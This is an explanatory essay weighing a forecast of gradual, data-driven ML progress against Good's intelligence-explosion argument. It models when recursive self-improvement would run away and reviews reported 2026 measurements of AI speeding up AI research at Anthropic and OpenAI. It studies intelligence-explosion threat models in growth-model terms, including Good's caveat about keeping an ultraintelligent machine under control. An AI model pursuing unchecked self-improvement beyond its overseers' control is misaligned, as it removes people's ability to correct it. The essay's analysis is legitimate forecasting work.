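# Will machine learning bring a singularity, or speed up research gradually through new ways of gathering and storing data?

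## The claim and the two forecasts it sets against each other

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. People who expect a great deal from it are divided between two forecasts. One is that AI systems will become able to design better AI systems, which will design better ones in turn, until progress becomes so fast that it causes a sharp break with earlier history, usually called the singularity. The other is that machine learning will speed up research step by step, scientists will change how they gather and store data to suit it, and it will become central to scientific work without such a break.

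The programmer George Hosu compressed the duller forecast into one sentence. Writing on the discussion forum LessWrong as George3d6, in *Boring machine learning is where it's at* (20 October 2021), he doubted that the spread of machine learning could bring about a singularity, but expected it to accelerate research and "open up new paradigms (mainly around data gathering and storage)", along with new problems that would put machine learning centre stage. That makes four claims:

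- Machine learning of the kind Hosu had in mind will not cause a singularity.
- It will make research faster.
- It will bring new practices for gathering and storing data.
- Those practices, and the new problems that come with them, will make machine learning central to research.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Research could speed up even if scientists keep storing their data as they do now. Laboratories could rebuild their archives for machines and gain little from it. The claim about a singularity is also independent of the rest, since an explosion in AI capability could still follow a decade of work on better databases.

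It is also the claim that Hosu supported least. He made it in passing, with no argument attached, and it covers less than it seems to. He doubted that the rising use of unglamorous prediction software could bring about a singularity. He did not argue that no AI system could. (The statistician David Donoho put forward a rival account of fast progress in 2023, built on shared data, shared code and public contests.)

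### Fitting, and why Hosu liked it boring

Hosu explained fitting in an interview with the programming show Podcast.__init__ while he was working on MindsDB, software that lets programmers with no training in statistics make predictions from their own tables. For example, a publisher might want to estimate the advertising revenue from a piece of content, knowing only how many people viewed it. A program can assume that revenue equals viewers times some number. It starts with a random number, compares the results with past records, adjusts the number, and repeats until the errors are small. The final rule therefore comes from the records without anyone having written it. A neural network is a much more complicated equation with millions of adjustable numbers, and a procedure called backpropagation uses each error to calculate how far to shift each number.

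The "boring" algorithm in Hosu's post is the boosted decision tree. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns of a table, such as whether a house is bigger than 100 square metres or newer than 1980. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Hosu preferred this to software that writes or sees because it does what brains do badly. People have been steering bodies and composing prose for a very long time, and he thought Seneca wrote philosophy as well as anyone now alive. But nobody can look over a table with millions of rows and millions of columns and pick out the strongest correlation. People struggle to find useful categories even in a table with a few thousand rows and a few dozen columns. Hosu added two more tasks of this sort, optimising three-dimensional structures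 under complex constraints and finding cycles in many measurements taken over time. He saw no ceiling on the new work that such software could open up, whereas software that imitates people takes over work they already do. He likened the market for human-like AI to the eighteenth-century market for whale oil, which was huge but had little room left to grow.

He also thought that human-like AI would destroy its own market. An assistant that calls a restaurant to book a table is useful only until everybody has one, because then there is software at both ends of the call and a simple booking interface works better.

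Hosu expects gradual change because he thinks institutions adapt slowly. He says scientists had yet to absorb forty years of machine learning, partly because the new methods change what a researcher's job is, but that its use kept growing under pressure from markets and common sense. So in his view, the pace depends on how fast people change their habits, and hardly at all on what the software can do.

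### What his readers objected to

Several of the sixteen comments under the post raised serious objections. One reader compared the self-destroying market to improving a city by bombing it and rebuilding it from scratch. New systems have to operate alongside old ones for years, and during that time something has to cope with human drivers and receptionists. Another reader challenged Hosu's dismissal of computer vision by pointing to surveillance and the image-processing chips in phones, and Hosu agreed that he had worded it wrongly.

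*Machine Learning You Can Get Excited About* (2021) is a blog reply by someone who worked in the fields that Hosu had dismissed. It accepts that machines are the right tool for millions of data points, but points out that human moderators cannot keep up with social media posts and that Google's Project Guideline lets people with impaired sight run without a human guide. Brains can follow a road effortlessly only when the eyes can see it. These examples are fair evidence against "minimal usefulness", though they don't affect the argument about giant tables.

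The division between human-like and "inhuman" problems met a stronger objection. A commenter noticed that methods developed for language and vision were starting to do best on inhuman problems too, and cited TaBERT (a language model adapted to read tables as strings of words), weather prediction and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Hosu replied that he was sorting problems, not methods. He also conceded a point he had not considered, that imitating people comes with large amounts of easily obtained training data and can produce designs that are useful elsewhere. If so, the flashy work he was advising people to skip may lead to better scientific tools. His low opinion of language models has held up badly. A computational biologist in the thread defended simple models, saying that deciding which results of a large automated screen deserve a follow-up is a problem with tabular data,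 which decision trees can handle quite well.

The comment that matters most for the singularity was about breadth. A decision tree trained on house prices can only predict house prices, while a language model trained to write poetry might also write about politics, mathematics or itself. Hosu replied that he had mentioned boosting only to illustrate a class of problems and had not meant to discount other designs. That is reasonable, but it does not address the difference in breadth. A house-price predictor cannot design its successor. If Hosu is right that *his* kind of machine learning cannot lead to a singularity, the most likely reason is that it is narrow, and that reason does not apply to broad systems.

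### Good's argument for an explosion

The case for a runaway depends on that breadth. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

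By definition, a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines, but an explosion does not follow from that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good leaves it implicit that the step repeats, with each system building a successor that is better at building than itself. The definition doesn't settle how much better each successor would be, or how soon it would arrive. If every generation is harder to improve than the last, the gains could shrink toward nothing even though each machine is better than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the explosion hypothesis, ended his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with a section that presents the matter as an open problem.

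In his one remark on how hard it would be to surpass human intelligence, Good called it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He was responding to a speaker on British television who had said in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because making human brains in the usual way was easier. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. His prediction of a sudden change depends on his guess that the further step to ultraintelligence would be small and cheap, and he gave no evidence for it.

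His record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. It was not, though the missed date does not refute the mechanism. He also expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural net, to learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, and to be good with ordinary language. For the early 1960s, that was a remarkably good description of how the field would develop.

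Good also expected a period of gradual change. He wrote that until the ultraintelligent machine arrives, people and machines working in close partnership will perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats. Years of steady, useful assistance to researchers cannot count against either forecast, because Hosu predicts them and Good predicts them for the period before the explosion.

### What "singularity" has meant

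The word "singularity" had entered the discussion before Good's essay. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster changes in technology and ways of life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first in print on the subject in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) attributed the coming change to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth.

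By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so much that Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* reproduces his list. The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development. In the strong version, this progress follows smooth curves, and people can predict when particular inventions will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future strange or, in the strong version, wholly unpredictable. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school. Its strong version compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement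 of similar size.

The strong versions of these views cannot all be true, because a future in which we can predict the dates of inventions is not unpredictable. Hosu's forecast directly conflicts only with the explosion. He more or less predicted that technology would speed up the making of technology.

The argument under that essay shows why "singularity" needs a definition. The essay's author concluded that the world was already living through a "slow rolling singularity", and that the minimum energy an ordinary computer must spend on each irreversible operation rules out a fast one. One commenter answered that physical limits are too many orders of magnitude above present machines to settle the question. Another said that no singularity had happened. The argument from physics does look weak, but the author and the second commenter hardly disagreed about the world, since they meant different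 things by the word. Hosu's forecast contradicts a singularity in the sense of a sudden break in history caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Ord uses the word more strictly, for a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. That is better called singular growth, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects actual growth to reach infinity.

### Three outcomes inside the word "gradual"

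"Gradual" is ambiguous too. Research might speed up once, from one steady pace to a faster one, which Ord lists among the possible results of AI systems helping to build AI systems. Or the pace might keep rising, though perhaps without ever leading to runaway growth. Predicting even a steady pace is a strong claim, because growth at a constant percentage rate compounds. Something that doubles every ten years is about a thousand times larger after a century.

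We can distinguish the two forecasts by taking any sensible measure of capability and comparing how long each successive doubling takes. The figures below are invented, and in each case the first doubling takes a year.

| Outcome | Months for each of the first five doublings | Months for ten doublings | Months for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 | no limit |
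| Rising growth rate, no break | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 | about 35 | no limit |
| Runaway | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | just under 24 | 24 |

In the middle row, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no date by which all the doublings must have happened. In the bottom row, the times add up to 24 months, so all the doublings would happen within two years. A real process would hit some obstacle before then, but its capability could grow enormously first.

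The two accelerating rows are identical for the first eighteen months. At the third doubling they differ by one month, which is well within the error of any existing measure of AI capability. Shrinking doubling times would therefore be good evidence that the rate isn't constant, but it would take several of them to give good evidence of a runaway. Finding out sooner would require looking at the cause, and whether the time needed to build each successor can keep falling.

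Doubling times also shrink when companies buy more chips and hire more people, even without help from AI systems, so an observer has to subtract the effect of that spending before crediting any feedback loop. The choice of measure also matters, because Good's argument is about the capability of machines and Hosu's sentence is about the pace of research. Capability could climb steeply while slow experiments held research back, and then the doubling times of one would be of very little use for judging the other.

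## When self-improvement would run away

Good took it for granted that machines able to design better machines would cause an explosion. Whether they would depends on how much faster improvement gets as the systems doing the work get better. The usual model of this is a single equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much a gain in capability adds to the speed. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, doubling A multiplies the speed by only about 1.4, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. With r = 1.5, it multiplies the speed by about 2.8, so each doubling takes less time.

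Suppose that k is 1 a year and A starts at 1. Then A grows like this:

| Exponent r | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

In the bottom row, A equals 1/(1 − t/2)² after t years, so it grows without bound as t approaches 2. The first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Every r above 1 also leads to a singularity. With the same k and starting value of A, it comes after 1/(r − 1) years, which is ten years for r = 1.1 and a century for r = 1.01.

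The equation must stop describing anything real by the date at which it gives an infinite value. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), written a month before that date. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A curve can fit well for a long time and then fail because the process behind it has changed.

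### Where the exponent comes from

Ord builds r out of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. It is at most 1 in Ord's version, because two teams working at the same time often make the same discovery or get in each other's way. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

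If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, which are invented values, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the number of researchers stays constant, only A^0.5 can grow on the right-hand side, so technology follows the top row of the table. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population, and therefore in the supply of researchers.

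AI could change this because research would then produce researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with each unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power devoted to research. If AI systems do all the work, then L = C·A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

As long as computing power stays constant, δ·C^λ is a constant, and this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra research labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of the work. The invented values give r = 1.3, so growth runs away instead of slowing, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before.

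This models cheaper labour more than rising intelligence, and Ord treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. It also assumes that doubling the number of copies of an AI system is as good as doubling the number of researchers. Readers challenged that assumption in comments on the forum post announcing *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the explosion hypothesis by Tom Davidson and a co-author who posts as cdkg. One commenter objected that every human researcher brings new ideas, training and experience, whereas copies of an AI system are identical. In reply, cdkg described a thought experiment about copying a star researcher called Ava. The copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring from the same pool would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this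 for a couple of copies, but replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "groupthink factory" because they would all share her blind spots.

The result depends heavily on who is right about Ava. If doubling efficiency multiplies useful research labour by 1.4 instead of 2, the exponent in the invented example falls from 1.3 to 0.9 and there is no singularity.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the letter r differently, for the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. This report calls that number the returns ratio. Its threshold is also one, and they explain why with a toy model in which hardware is constant and AI researchers write papers.

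Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, because the number of researchers doubles.

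Li and colleagues show how to convert between the two quantities. The returns ratio is λ/β, and the exponent in Ord's equation is 1 + β × (returns ratio − 1), so both pass one together. They otherwise differ. The invented values give a returns ratio of 1.6 and an exponent of 1.3, so anyone comparing published values of "r" has to check which one the author means. Eth and Davidson's rough estimate of the returns ratio with hardware fixed is 0.5 to 2, a range that includes the threshold of one, and they put the chance of a software explosion under those conditions at between 30% and 60%.

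### Improvement comes in turns

In all these equations, research speeds up as soon as A rises. Real AI systems improve in steps. Each one has to be designed and trained before it can work on the next, which may take months. Ord shows that this difference changes the conditions for a singularity.

If improvements in the r = 1.5 example come into use only once every six months, each turn adds half a year of progress at the speed the system had when the turn began. At year 2, when the continuous curve became infinite, A is only about 8.8. It reaches 72 at year 3, about 4,100 at year 4 and about 25 million at year 5. But A can't become infinite on any date, because only finitely many turns fit before it and each adds a finite amount. A larger r would make the numbers bigger without changing this.

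So a singularity requires the turns themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a turn the generation time. Write T_n for the length of the nth turn and ΔA_n for the amount it adds to A. His theorem is:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣT_n converges and ΣΔA_n diverges to +∞.

For self-improvement to run away, its infinitely many turns must take a finite total time, and their gains must add up to more than any limit. A process that easily meets one condition but narrowly misses the other will not run away.

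Ord gives two strange examples, which we can work through with numbers. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. Yet there is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. In the second example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite sum, so this process has a singularity after about a hundred years, even though A rises by only about 225 in the first ninety.

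The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a more realistic model in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI systems took over the research that makes computers faster, each doubling in speed would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4 years, and the tenth doubling would be complete about a day and a half before the four years were up.

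If no doubling can take less than half a year, perhaps because it takes that long to manufacture and install new chips, the doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 years and so on forever. Their sum is infinite, so there is no longer a singularity. Computers are still 16 times as fast by year 4, and their speed then quadruples every year, which makes them about 65,000 times as fast by year 10. Without any help from AI, their speed would double every two years, and they would be 32 times as fast by year 10.

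Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on how short a turn can be. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the surrounding software that lets a model plan and use tools) in seconds, but these rewrites probably stop bringing improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. Better methods for the main phase of training take months to develop, and a new generation of the machines that print chips can take decades.

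Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. But developers would have to use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run instead of making the system more capable. Nobody in this debate thinks runs could keep shrinking forever, so the practical question is how short they could get.

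In a related continuous model from Li and colleagues, each improvement starts to help with research after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay at all removes the singularity, however strong the feedback is. With a three-month delay and their illustrative parameters, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An A of 10 would then grow to roughly 100 in about six months, 10,000 in another six, and 100 million in six more.

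This makes the growth rate a poor warning sign for a singularity in the strict sense. Suppose an AI system's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would increase about 310-fold in the first year and a further 260,000-fold in the second, but there would never be a singularity. Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

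### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion requires such unusual growth that its advocates need very strong evidence, and that they haven't provided it, though he doesn't argue that an explosion is impossible. The hypothesis he attacks is demanding because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

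One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the deepest and hardest to fool. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Transistor counts on computer chips doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad adds that using AI systems as researchers would not help with this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

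These examples show that β is greater than zero, but the equation already includes β, and even the explosive version of the toy model has diminishing returns. The chip example actually counts against Thorstad. An eighteenfold fall in productivity at a constant rate of progress means that research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of output, far above the threshold of one. A chip industry needs factories and money as well as researchers, so this doesn't prove that automated chip research would run away, but it does mean that a runaway is compatible with a steep fall in research productivity.

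A similar exchange took place under Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. One commenter pointed out that standard growth models can produce hyperbolic growth (the kind in the bottom row of the first table) even when returns to research diminish strongly, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and that economic output can pay for more AI workers. A defender replied that the paper had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, only one of five reasons for doubt, and that proponents of a singularity still needed to give a strong argument. That is a fair account of the paper, but it leaves the objection from diminishing returns much weaker than it first appears. The outcome depends on the size of β compared with λ, and general facts about ideas getting harder to find do not settle that.

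Thorstad's point about how long rapid growth can last is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the hypothesis by observing that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they could design. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't tell us what happens after many rounds of improvement. Ord's mathematics supports this objection and shows that a similar one applies to the sceptics. Whether a process is singular depends on its entire future course, so returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

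Eth and Davidson accept that the returns ratio must eventually fall below one, because there is a limit to what any program can do on a given amount of hardware. They see no reason why that limit should be just above human ability. By common estimates, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, while developers in early 2025 were using close to 10^26 to train the largest AI systems. So it seems possible to learn much more from the same amount of computation, though this doesn't show that AI researchers could find out how.

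Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that drive it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of rating points every year is multiplying its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, and its progress can be described as linear or exponential. Ord shows that the singularity doesn't depend on this choice, since a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date. The choice does matter if one of the measures has a ceiling. The average time between a system's mistakes can go to infinity while its accuracy only reaches 100%, and a system that never makes a mistake on routine office work would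 not be infinitely intelligent.

Bottlenecks are the more serious problem for a singularity. If AI made nine-tenths of the work in a process instant, but nobody could speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would become only ten times as fast. Thorstad applies this to the parts of an algorithm and to the physical side of AI, such as mining, power supply and building chip factories. A lack of real-world data could have the same effect.

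Eth and Davidson take the computing power needed for experiments particularly seriously as one of these bottlenecks. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can often learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But the software progress that Eth and Davidson use as evidence happened while researchers were getting more and more hardware, so, as they acknowledge, it is weak evidence about what would happen if the hardware stayed the same. Others in the discussion under Harris's summary said that developers can trade one input for another, for instance by using extra computing power to generate training data. This may ease a bottleneck, but it would have to work repeatedly for every essential step to bring the generation time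 down to zero.

In Ord's terms, a bottleneck of this kind sets a minimum generation time. If a generation takes ten months and one month of that is work that nobody can speed up, no generation will take less than a month. Thorstad and Ord therefore agree that such a bottleneck rules out a singularity. In this example, AI development could still become up to ten times as fast as before.

### Fast growth without a singularity

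Ord points out that if AI developers worked ten times faster, they would make a decade's worth of progress at the human pace each year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. The defender of Thorstad's paper distinguished *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising, from *accelerated* growth, whose rate has jumped to a higher level. The singularity hypothesis in Thorstad's sense requires accelerating growth, so a permanent tenfold jump would not be evidence for either side, although few people living through it would call it gradual.

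The main reply in *Rebooting the singularity* relies on this gap. Davidson and his co-author separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version has better arguments and faces less compelling objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and their own growth model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another assessment of the philosophers' criticisms, reaches a similar position. It rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety.

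The fizzle that Eth and Davidson describe is also fast. Suppose AI software is doubling in capability every month when AI systems take over the research, and the returns ratio is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress keeps slowing and never runs away, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. With a returns ratio of 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and they would keep getting shorter until physical limits or something else intervened.

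Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The rate would climb as AI systems took over more of the work, level off much higher once each round of improvement could get no shorter, and finally fall as capability approached some ceiling. The later slowdown would hardly matter to anyone who had to respond while the rate was still climbing.

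Hosu could therefore be right to doubt a singularity but wrong to expect gradual change. A singularity is impossible if the generation time has a minimum, which it almost certainly does. Change is gradual only if that minimum is long and each generation brings modest gains. If each generation doubles capability and takes at least two years, AI improves no faster than Moore's law. If each doubling takes a month, AI improves 4,096-fold in a year, still without a singularity.

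## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Outsiders cannot see how fast an AI company's internal models improve, so most evidence comes from the companies themselves. The main exception is an inspection by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

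### What METR measured at Anthropic

The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held around fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use.

AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15.

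The statistical margin around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic.

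METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8. METR is less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably contributed, but it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the explanation. That claim doesn't cover the computing power used for experiments or for running AI agents.

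Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

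There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies for access, and one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

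The larger problem is that benchmarks capture only part of models' progress. METR's estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, which makes it harder to distinguish a very good model from a better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and likewise concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

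Even so, an acceleration of this size matters under Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

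### One jump or a steeper climb

A doubled pace is accelerated growth, but a runaway would require the pace to keep rising. One year of data provides little evidence about whether it will, because the same graph could result from a single good model, a permanent move to a higher speed, or the start of further acceleration.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit the single-jump account quite well. In that account, progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, in spring 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit, because they show progress continuing faster than the old trend.

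dprkay tried a mixture of the two explanations. After leaving out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this matched the points quite well. It is an informal exercise on a handful of models, with charts that Claude drew. But it is a useful reminder that part of METR's 1.9 could be a gain that happened once. It also leaves a considerable acceleration after the jump.

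### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposed that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

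To get this figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and what part AI played, and a separate Claude model then graded the category on a scale from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached complete autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

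The 26% is therefore the share of work above a threshold. If many categories were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved all of them above it by August. Anthropic also used its own model to grade the tasks and has not released the individual ratings, so nobody outside the company can see which kinds of work crossed the threshold.

Nor does a share of the work translate directly into speed. Even if AI did its 26% instantly, the other tasks would be a bottleneck, and if none of them could stand in for another, research would become at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The limit is higher if tasks can partly replace each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives it as

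maximum speed-up in research labour = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With α = 0.26 and Tadepalli's main value of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 2.2, however much computing power the AI systems have. Anthropic's real position could be better than this, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. It could also be worse, because an AI system can take over a task without doing it any faster than the person who used to do it.

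OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for each day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as three days of research output, but the figure measures effort, which includes time agents spend on dead ends. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day running agents, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting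 in January 2025.

The experiment count is probably the most useful of these figures because experiments test ideas about AI, but it doesn't measure how good the ideas were. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures, since research has many potential bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities and judge the results. A second post in November, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), classifies agent use as an input, and experiments, changed lines of code and OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index as outputs. Only the index is meant to measure whether the models got better.

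### From eight times the code to less than twice the research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what that increase in activity would mean for research progress, though some colleagues at METR dispute Kwa's conclusions.

The simplest version assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing, in proportion to the time each used to take:

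U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

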